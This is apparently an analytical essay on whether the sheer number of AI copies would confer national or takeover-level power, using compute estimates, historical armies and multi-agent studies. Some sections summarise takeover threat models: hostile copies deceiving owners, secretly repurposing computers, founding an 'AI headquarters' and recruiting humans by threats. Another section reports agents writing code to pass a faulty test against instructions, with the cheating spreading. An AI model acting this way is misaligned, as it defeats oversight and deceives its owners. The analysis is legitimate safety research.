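Karnofsky assumes the fourth premise for the sake of argument and leaves the reasons for it to later essays, but his conclusion depends heavily on it. In the first section's terms, he estimates a population, assumes each copy contributes as much as a skilled person, and sets the mobilized share at 100 percent. The 300 million copies equal about 4 percent of the 7.9 billion people then alive, and the Dutch Republic had 4 to 6 percent of its population in its army in the 1670s. If every country mobilized at the Dutch rate, humanity would have at least as many soldiers as there were copies. At the Qing rate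 of 0.2 percent, the copies would outnumber human soldiers by about twenty to one.

One objection to the argument is that many companies and governments would have AI, so they would keep each other in check. Karnofsky replies that if the AIs coordinate, what matters is "the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans". The resources are important to this reply, because Britain's defeat of the more populous Qing China makes numbers alone look like a weak reason to fear the copies. The third premise is that the copies would get these resources by earning money and renting hardware. A reader who doubts that premise has much less reason to accept the conclusion, even if Karnofsky is right about the number.

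### From training compute to copies

The number of copies comes from a simple division:

copies for a year = operations to train the model ÷ (operations per second to run one copy × seconds in a year)

An operation is a single addition or multiplication. Karnofsky based his inputs on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimated how much computation human-level AI would need, partly by comparison with biological brains. He assumed 10^30 operations for training and 10^14 per second for running one copy. A year has about 3.16 × 10^7 seconds, so

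10^30 ÷ (10^14 × 3.16 × 10^7) ≈ 317 million

The arithmetic is right, but the result is an amount of work, 317 million copy-years. How many copies could run at once depends on how long the training took. If the company's computers trained the model in a year, they could run 317 million copies at once. If they trained it in 100 days, they must be faster and could run nearly 1.2 billion. Both figures assume that the computers run a model as efficiently as they train it, which they usually don't.

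The number of copies falls in proportion to the computation needed to run each one. Karnofsky assumed 10^14, about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. He notes that using all of her central estimates would give more copies, because they also imply a much bigger training run. But a model can use far more computation per answer than he assumed. Since 2024, AI companies have sold reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. If a model needs a hundred times as many steps to match a person, its owner can run only a hundredth as many copies.

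The last two rows of the table use inputs from *Compute Forecast*, which accompanied the 2025 scenario AI 2027. *Compute Forecast* predicted that by early 2027 the leading company would use about 2 × 10^28 operations to train a model with 10 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a piece of text a little shorter than a word.

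| | Operations to train | Operations per second per copy | Copies for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's inputs | 10^30 | 10^14 | 317 million |
| Ten times the running cost | 10^30 | 10^15 | 32 million |
| A hundred times the running cost | 10^30 | 10^16 | 3.2 million |
| AI 2027's model at 10 tokens per second | 2 × 10^28 | 2 × 10^14 | 3.2 million |
| AI 2027's model at 230 tokens per second | 2 × 10^28 | 4.6 × 10^15 | 140,000 |

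Karnofsky was imagining a system from around 2036, and he pointed out that a later date would only increase his numbers. If human-level AI instead comes sooner, from a smaller training run, its makers will probably start with fewer copies than he expected.

### How many copies could run today

Karnofsky wrote before ChatGPT existed, and analysts can now base the estimate on the chips an AI company actually has. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, according to Epoch AI. An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), so OpenAI's chips could do about 3.4 × 10^21. At Karnofsky's figure of 10^14 operations per second per copy, that is enough for 34 million copies if the chips run at full speed, or about 7 million at a more realistic 20 percent of full speed. The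 same chips would need more than nine years at full speed to do the 10^30 operations in the training run he assumed.

Estimates of the number of copies actually running are much less consistent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, put the number of GPT-5 instances at around 200,000 in August 2025. The figure appears in *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Two months later, Epoch AI's central estimate for OpenAI was 7 million human-equivalent workers. Epoch estimated that GPT-5 was producing about 19 trillion tokens a day, or 220 million a second. For 200,000 instances to produce that much, each would have had to write about 1,100 tokens a second, far faster than users saw GPT-5 write. Yudkowsky and Soares may have been counting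 copies of the model loaded into memory, each of which can serve many users at once.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates the output of the world's Blackwell chips, a newer Nvidia design that made up about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Running a large open model, these chips could generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second. Each user would get at least 35 tokens per second, so the chips could serve at most 14 million to 570 million users or agents at a time. The range depends only on the length of the input. The low figures are for requests with 128,000 tokens, which are typical of agents doing long tasks, and the high figures are for requests with 8,000.

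In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the 14 million would now be about 65 million, so Li and Bye's forecast of tens to hundreds of millions of copies on hardware built through 2027 seems reasonable. Well before 2036, the world is also likely to have enough hardware to run several hundred million copies of some capable model, which is the number from Karnofsky that looked extravagant in 2022. But the copies would belong to many different companies, and people would be using most of them for other things.

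### What one copy is

A copy is a poor unit for counting, partly because its owner can trade numbers for speed. To write each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, so it saves time to read them once and write the next token for hundreds of conversations together. The chip must also store notes on every conversation, and these take up more memory as the conversation grows. AI 2027 worked out two ways of using the same 1,000 chips of a hypothetical 2027 design:

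| | Copies | Tokens per second for each | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many copies as fit in memory | 440,000 | 45 | 20 million |
| Fewer, faster copies | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.35 million |

The first arrangement has 440 times as many copies but does only about 15 times as much work. A company might still prefer the second, with its faster copies, because some problems have to be solved one step at a time. If it switched, its "population" would fall by more than 99 percent even though it still had all its chips. Human populations can't change in this way, because a country can't combine 440 slow workers into one fast worker.

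How many workers a copy equals also depends on how many hours it runs and how good its work is. Epoch AI assumed that a person thinks at 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. It also found that GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which comes to 800,000 to 8 million tokens for a day's work. An agent that writes 35 tokens a second around the clock produces about 3 million tokens a day. That equals the work of about 13 people if each of its tokens is worth as much as a token of human thought, or between 0.4 and 4 people if the software tasks are the better guide. GPT-5 is a 2025 model, and newer ones may need fewer tokens.

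The same problem affects 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a personal blog post that estimated only 6.8 million "digital employees" worldwide. The post assumed each one works a 40-hour week and writes 57.6 million tokens a month. Epoch AI's figure for human thought comes to about 4.8 million tokens a month. Using that figure instead would raise the estimate to roughly 80 million with the same number of chips.

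It isn't even clear where one AI ends and another begins. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) estimates how many AI systems might soon be candidates for moral concern. Shiller points out that people can clone a system, split it into two versions or move it to other hardware, and that one model on one cluster of chips might play a hundred virtual friends. He counts each friend separately, because that is how users would see them. Counting total computation would avoid the problem, but then somebody has to decide how much computation counts as one person.

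Shiller thinks there could be hundreds of millions of such minds by the early 2030s, a number close to Karnofsky's. But in his median forecast, most are virtual friends, personal secretaries and characters in computer games, and he expects demand to limit their number more than computing power does. Unless somebody could switch them to other work, counting them as a workforce or an army would be like counting all 400 million subjects of the Qing emperor as soldiers. Switching software to other work is much easier than turning Qing subjects into soldiers was, but the owners would have to agree or lose control of their machines.

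### Amodei's country of geniuses

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also compares copies to a nation. In a statement on the 2025 AI summit in Paris, which Anthropic published, he wrote that AI would soon resemble "an entirely new state populated by highly intelligent people". In January 2026 he asked readers to imagine being the national security adviser of a major state when a country of 50 million geniuses appears. He thinks such a country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to.

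Amodei doesn't explain how he arrived at 50 million. He expects each of a company's millions of instances to run at 10 to 100 times human speed. Five million instances at ten times human speed would do as much thinking as 50 million people. But he also asks readers to imagine the 50 million taking ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. This counts the speed twice if the 50 million already includes it; otherwise, the country does as much thinking as 500 million people.

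The exact number matters less to Amodei's argument than to Karnofsky's, because Amodei's geniuses are all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He also admits that the analogy is "not perfect", since the geniuses might be anything from completely obedient to strange and alien in their motives. An obedient country of geniuses would add to the power of whoever owned it, so he worries about dictators and companies as well as the AI itself.

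In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei treats headcount much more directly as national power. He imagines a virtual country of 100 million geniuses and assigns 10 million each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research, intelligence and general science. He expects AI like this to become the dominant source of military and economic power for any nation. But he doesn't say how much each additional strategist would add once a thousand were already at work.

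In a better comparison, he writes that a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind could be like Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. The Marines would win because of their weapons, even if outnumbered several times over, much as the British beat larger Qing garrisons. So the comparison supports his conclusion about power but gives little support to the idea that the number of geniuses produces it.

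### Numbers or ability

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that AI could overpower humanity but think the number of copies matters little. They don't expect an AI instance ever to be much like an individual person, and they think a superintelligence could be dangerous without a civilization's worth of copies. They also think the hard part is getting a computer to do something at all, and that doing it in enormous volume soon follows. For example, only the most expensive computers could at first recognize speech or draw 3D graphics in real time, but cheaper ones could within a few years. They therefore expect a million instances to be running soon after AI becomes capable enough for a million to take over.

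This is a good reason to watch ability more closely than numbers, because a skill that one copy has can easily spread to all the others. But there may be too few chips for large numbers of copies to follow "soon". Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year while the capacity to produce them grew 3.4-fold. If a new ability took an enormous amount of computation per task, the chips it needed would also be in demand for everything else people want from AI. That could delay large numbers, though models have been getting cheaper to run at any given level of ability.

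Other criticisms concern what the copies can do. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work. The six included the two that led its index of AI capabilities, and none met the standard it expects of employees. If no copy of a model can do a task well enough, running a million copies may not help much.

A workforce of AI copies can be small relative to the world's workforce but very large relative to a single field. Epoch AI notes that its 7 million digital workers are about a hundredth of the world's working population or less, too few to cause explosive economic growth. But the leading AI companies had only around 10,000 employees in total in 2025, and not all of them were researchers. If AI could do these companies' research and one company assigned all 7 million digital workers to it, they would outnumber the 10,000 employees by about 700 to one.

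## Which sources of national power AI copies would inherit

A company that put 7 million copies to work on AI research would still need electricity to run them, useful tasks to give them and a way to check the results. The small countries that won their wars usually had supporting advantages like these. Britain had warships, Japan had trained reserves and transports, and Chinggis Khan had an army that obeyed him instead of its clan chiefs. Copying a model duplicates only some of these advantages.

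What the copies would inherit also depends heavily on who directs them. Amodei compares obedient copies to a country of mercenaries, who could use everything their employer already has. The hostile copies Karnofsky describes would have to acquire much of this themselves.

### Skill

A new copy starts with everything the model learned in training, whereas Maurice of Nassau's musketeers needed months of drill. An army that loses half its soldiers has to replace veterans with recruits, but if an enemy destroyed half of a company's chips, the copies on the remaining chips would be as skilled as before. The owner can also improve all the copies at once by training the model further.

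Every copy shares the model's faults too. Suppose a trick has a 1 percent chance of fooling any given guard. If an enemy tries it on 1,000 human guards who react independently, it will fool about ten. If he tries it on 1,000 identical copies in identical situations, it will probably fool none, but there is a 1 percent chance it will fool them all. Real copies vary more than this because their outputs are partly random and their inputs differ. But an enemy with access to one copy can keep trying tricks until he finds one that works, then use it on the rest.

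Some of the shared faults affect ordinary work. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) described giving models the kinds of tasks Epoch AI's staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The two best models earned 65 percent of the available marks on average. Their successors still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees in November, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026). A human team can hire somebody who is strong where another member is weak. More copies of the same model can't fill such gaps, though an owner could mix different models or, as Amodei expects, train groups of copies for particular jobs.

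### The mobilized share

Germany had about 12 percent of its people in the military in 1943, and the Mongols may have reached 19 percent. AI copies don't need to raise children or grow food, so all of them can work day and night.

This share is so high partly because it leaves out the people who support the copies, such as those who make the chips and run the power stations. Similarly, counting only the Confederacy's free people makes its war effort look more impressive than it was, because enslaved people did much of the farm work. Copies depend even more on workers outside the count.

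The owner may also have other uses for the copies. Most of them serve customers, whose payments help pay for the chips. A company that moved every copy to research or weapons design would lose this income immediately. In an emergency, a government could make up the loss, just as wartime governments pay soldiers who would otherwise earn wages in civilian jobs.

### Upkeep and who keeps the surplus

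AI copies need electricity and chip time as people need food. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how the company's own researchers use AI, gives some idea of the cost. The median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day in October at list prices, and the average researcher had agents running for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That works out to about $420 per agent workday, a rough estimate because it divides a median by an average and OpenAI presumably pays less than list prices. It suggests that an agent can cost about as much as a well-paid employee.

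The argument for counting only net resources therefore applies to copies as well:

owner's surplus = number of copies × (value of a copy's work − cost of running it)

Suppose a copy costs $420 a day. If its daily work is worth $500, a million copies earn their owner $80 million a day. If the work is worth only $400, the owner loses $20 million a day, and adding copies increases the loss.

The owner of AI copies can take nearly all the surplus they produce, so long as the copies are under control and somebody monitors their work. A copy has no wages and no household to support, and its owner can record everything it writes. Qing officials, by contrast, could keep much of what peasants paid because the emperor couldn't watch them. Since the owner takes the surplus, copies that acted against their owner would start with no money of their own.

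### Money, weapons and supply

Japan bought its battleships from British yards and borrowed almost half the cost of its war with Russia. AI copies would not inherit shipyards or credit from their training. Breaking into computers is the main form of power that doesn't depend on such resources, since a copy that knows how to do it needs little equipment beyond the computer it runs on.

In his Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky describes how hostile copies might get the rest. They could earn money by trading or inventing things, and have human allies rent property and servers for them. They could also make a company's computers appear to be doing their normal work while using them for something else. He thinks they would need at least one site under their control, which he calls an "AI headquarters", because people could otherwise attack or shut down the few places where most of the servers are. Britain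 ended the First Opium War by cutting the canal that carried food to Beijing, and a data centre's power line is a much easier target.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligent AI to have less trouble with supply. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they argue that it could start with the computers, robots and laboratories that people have already built, and use them to build its own. This is plausible for machines that a computer can control remotely. But that infrastructure needs a very large number of people to run it, so the AI would have to hide what it was doing from them, or persuade or force them to keep working.

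Hostile copies would find credit harder to acquire than cash. Lenders trusted Holland because the people who voted on its taxes also held its debt. Someone who helped hostile copies in return for a promise of good treatment would have no such protection, since nobody could make the copies keep their promise once they had won. An owner who directs obedient copies can still sign contracts and borrow against the company's income.

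### Foreign manpower

The Mongols conquered the Song with the help of Chinese soldiers, Muslim engineers and officers who had changed sides. AI copies would also need people's help, at least until robots could do most physical work. Amodei answers the objection that copies have no bodies partly by noting that people already do a great deal for others they have never met. Karnofsky lists deception, threats and sincere promises as ways copies could recruit people.

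The people the Mongols recruited could see an army outside their walls, and many had already lost faith in their own rulers. AI copies without an army would have to rely more on money and secrecy. Money can be enough for work that looks harmless, such as renting a warehouse. It is less reliable when workers can tell what the work is for, since any of them might report it.

If the copies are obedient, they would instead be comparable to foreign manpower. A small state with enough chips could use them for labour that its own people couldn't supply, as the Dutch Republic used German and Scottish soldiers.

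The table is this reference's own assessment, and several of its entries could change quickly.

| Source of power | Copies that obey an owner | Copies that act against their owner |
|---|---|---|
| Individual skill | Have it from the start, along with shared faults | The same |
| High mobilized share | Have it, if the owner gives up other uses | Have it only if the copies cooperate |
| Upkeep | Depend on the owner, who keeps the surplus | Depend on the owner until they can earn or steal |
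| Organization | Owner's staff and software supply much of it | Must develop it, probably in secret |
| Capital and credit | Depend on the owner | Must acquire them |
| Weapons and supply | Depend on the owner or a government | Must acquire them, apart from computer attacks |
| Foreign manpower | Serve as the owner's foreign manpower | Must recruit people |

### When a team of agents beats one agent

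Experiments on cooperation between AI agents, which are models that can use tools and carry out multi-step tasks, have had mixed results. Copies of one model may therefore not cooperate well from the start, even though they have no clans or rival fleets.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 set-ups, with the same instructions, tools and total computation for both. On financial analysis, which is easy to divide into parts, teams with a central coordinator scored 81 percent higher than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent. Teams also tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time.

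By Kim and colleagues' measure, agents working separately amplified errors by a factor of about 17, compared with 4 when a coordinator checked their work. Their statistical model explained only 37 percent of the variation in results, so the 45 percent threshold is a rough guide.

A team can also appear to benefit from cooperation when it has merely made more attempts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies for this problem. In one of them, a single attempt was right 67 percent of the time. Accuracy rose to 74.7 percent when five copies answered separately and the most common answer won, but only to 71.5 percent when the five debated before answering. Debate therefore removed about 40 percent of the gain from using five copies. Across the nine studies, teams scored 4.2 points lower on average than agents that didn't communicate and had either several attempts or a matching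 budget.

Debate adds little when every copy has the same model and the same information. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measure the problem with a formula from survey statistics. If N copies answer a question and ρ is the correlation between any two of their answers, the copies are worth

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. When ρ is 0.1, 30 copies are worth 7.7 independent ones and a million are worth only 10. In their experiments, 30 debating copies of one small model produced about as much variety as one or two. Teams that mixed different models did better. The results come mostly from small models, and more capable ones might disagree more usefully.

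The burden of communication also grows with the number of agents. If each of ten agents reads a message from every other agent, they read 90 messages in total, while 10,000 agents would read about 100 million. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that as teams of one model grew, performance rose and then fell, while the amount of text they used rose with the square of team size. Armies limit communication with a chain of command. In Chinggis Khan's decimal system, each commander led ten men or ten units, so 10,000 men needed only about 11,000 links between commanders and those directly below them.

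For agents that serve users, *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) argues that anyone who wants to use a team of agents should have to justify it. This is sensible advice for somebody with a fixed budget, but it applies less to national power, because a country that builds more chips can run more copies without taking computation away from the ones it has. A single agent can't use unlimited computation, so a large team may be the only way to use the extra chips.

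Large teams are most useful when a task splits into small pieces that somebody can check. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) cites a system that completed a million-step task without an error by giving each step to a separate call to the model. A model that gets one step in 10,000 wrong would make about 100 mistakes in a million steps. If three copies vote on each step and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only about three times in 100 million, so the task has a 97 percent chance of finishing without an error. Voting doesn't help if the copies all make the same mistakes.

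### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The most impressive result from a large team is in mathematics. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. They proved that the equations for fluid motion can produce infinite speeds in a finite time. About 10,000 agents worked at once in the group that found the proof, and finished 88 hours after the first agents started, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

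The group wrote about 130 billion tokens. At Epoch AI's rate of 240,000 tokens for a person's working day, that is around 2,200 years of human work. One agent writing at the average speed would have needed a century to write as much. The agents also sent 2.7 million messages, or about three per agent per hour, so they can't have spent much of their time talking with the whole group.

People did some of the organizing. OpenAI's researchers chose the problems and assigned different groups of agents to prove or disprove the conjecture. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, the Euler equations, in about 50 hours, the researchers moved agents from other projects to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to share each group's best ideas with the others. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*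 describes the agents as working under the mathematicians' direction. OpenAI also supplied the resources, and it put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

The result shows that 10,000 agents can work on one hard problem without getting in each other's way so much that they fail, but it doesn't show how much their number mattered. The model was also far more capable than the ones OpenAI had released, and OpenAI's account doesn't include a smaller group with the same model and the Euler solution for comparison. A hundred agents might have needed a few weeks, or might never have found the proof. Mathematics also suits large teams unusually well. The team can make thousands of attempts and keep only the one that succeeds, which a general can't do, and a computer can check the finished proof.

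### When bad habits spread

Groups of copies can also have problems with discipline. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on about 20,000 agents. The agents had to write programs, but one of the tests was faulty, and correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. In the basic experiment, 7 percent of agents working alone did so anyway. In teams, 94 percent of agents that saw that a teammate had cheated and the system had accepted the work also cheated.

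Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network cheated on purpose. Among the others, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of those without one.

An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheating programs, but a third of the agents who saw those programs cheated anyway, probably in part because they could still see a working method in the record. Unlike the Qing officials, who lied to their emperor because he couldn't find out, these agents copied cheats that a reviewer had already caught.

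Other results are more encouraging. Warnings from honest agents cut cheating in the networks from 30 to 12 percent after three rounds. When the networks moved to a second problem, none of the agents cheated. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test every time it saw a cheat accepted. Vaid tested only programming problems with one broken test and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the rates may be very different in ordinary use.

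The experiments give reasons to worry both less and more about the danger from copies. Agents that copy each other's bad behaviour are less useful to an owner, who can't trust their work. But if rule-breaking can spread through a group without anybody planning it, hostile copies might need less deliberate coordination than Karnofsky's scenario suggests. Still, the agents' rule-breaking in the experiments, writing code to pass a faulty test, is far less serious than joining a revolt.

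### Returns to parallel work

Economists who model research often assume that

output is proportional to N^λ

where N is the number of researchers and λ measures how much they lose by duplicating each other's work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much. If λ is 0, extra researchers add nothing. At λ = 0.5, a million copies do the work of a thousand working without overlap, because the square root of a million is a thousand.

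| Copies | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 million | 32 | 1,000 | 32,000 | 1 million |
| 100 million | 100 | 10,000 | 1 million | 100 million |

The choice of λ matters more than most disagreements about the number of copies. If λ is 0.5, the 7 million copies that outnumber AI researchers 700 to one would do only about 26 times as much research as those researchers, assuming each copy is as good as a researcher.

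Growth economists commonly use values of λ between 0.5 and 1, but these are often assumptions. Measuring λ is hard because research can slow down for other reasons, especially if the easier discoveries come first. Even a good estimate for people might not apply to copies. When a field hires many more people, the newcomers may be less able than those already there, whereas copies are all equally able. Rival laboratories duplicate work because they keep secrets from each other, which one owner's copies needn't do. But copies of one model tend to have the same ideas, and they may have to share a limited number of chips or laboratories for their experiments. No human field has suddenly grown a thousandfold, so any estimate for copies has to extrapolate far beyond the data.

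As a rough comparison, Bertalanič and Fortuna found that on one set of mathematical questions, the variety of answers from N copies that didn't debate grew roughly as N^0.25, up to 30 copies. That would be a very low λ, but the copies were all answering the same question. A team that divided a project into different tasks should do better.

When λ is low, making copies faster raises output more than making more of them. Doubling each copy's speed doubles output, but doubling the number of copies multiplies it by only 1.4 when λ is 0.5. In AI 2027's example, 440,000 slow copies write 15 times as much text as 1,000 copies that are each 30 times as fast, but the fast copies get more research done if λ is below about 0.56.

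AI companies' own research gives some evidence about the effect of adding agents. OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them in October 2026, up from 23 percent in March, although the researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for running models. Researchers also complained about the agents' judgement. If people must choose the tasks and check the results, their time will limit how much a company gains from more agents.

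According to The Rundown AI, the research group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. Doubling the speed of AI development would be a very large effect, but much smaller than you would expect from counting agents, since OpenAI's researchers already had several days of agent work for each day they worked themselves. The two companies' figures aren't directly comparable, and METR's assessment wasn't a controlled experiment.

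### How quickly could copies get what they lack?

In the historical cases, power depended mostly on things other than population size, and many of these took years to build. The Qing had 400 million subjects but couldn't bring 10,000 soldiers together at Zhenhai. So an estimate that a company could run 300 million AI copies doesn't establish that they could overpower anyone. It leaves open whether the copies would work together and whether they could control the computers they run on.

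But the Mongols and Meiji Japan also lacked most of these things at the start. In 1206 the Mongols had no siege engineers and hardly any clerks. By 1241 their officials had enrolled about 105,000 soldiers in north China. Japan was a collection of lords' domains in 1868, and by 1905 it had beaten Russia. Each took roughly 35 years to acquire what it needed, mostly by hiring, copying or capturing what others had built.

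Copies might do this much faster. Once one of them learned to run a supply network, the owner could give that skill to all the others, while Japan had to train its officers one class at a time. Physical work would be harder to speed up. Suppose half of Japan's 37 years went into planning and learning and the other half into building things. Doing the first half 100 times as fast would still leave about 19 years. Amodei accepts that the response time of the physical world may limit his geniuses. Copies could save some of the remaining time by buying or seizing what already exists, and those working for a powerful government would hardly have to wait.

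The Mongols and Japan are also famous because they succeeded. China spent about thirty years buying and copying Western weapons during its self-strengthening movement, but still lost to Japan in 1895. A country with enough people or money to catch up can still fail, and hostile AI copies would have to catch up while people tried to stop them.

A small number of AI copies isn't necessarily safe. Well-organized forces have beaten much larger populations, and 10,000 copies working together could be more dangerous than 100 million answering customers' questions. Counting copies also wouldn't detect a change in how they were organized, like Chinggis Khan's reorganization of the Mongols.
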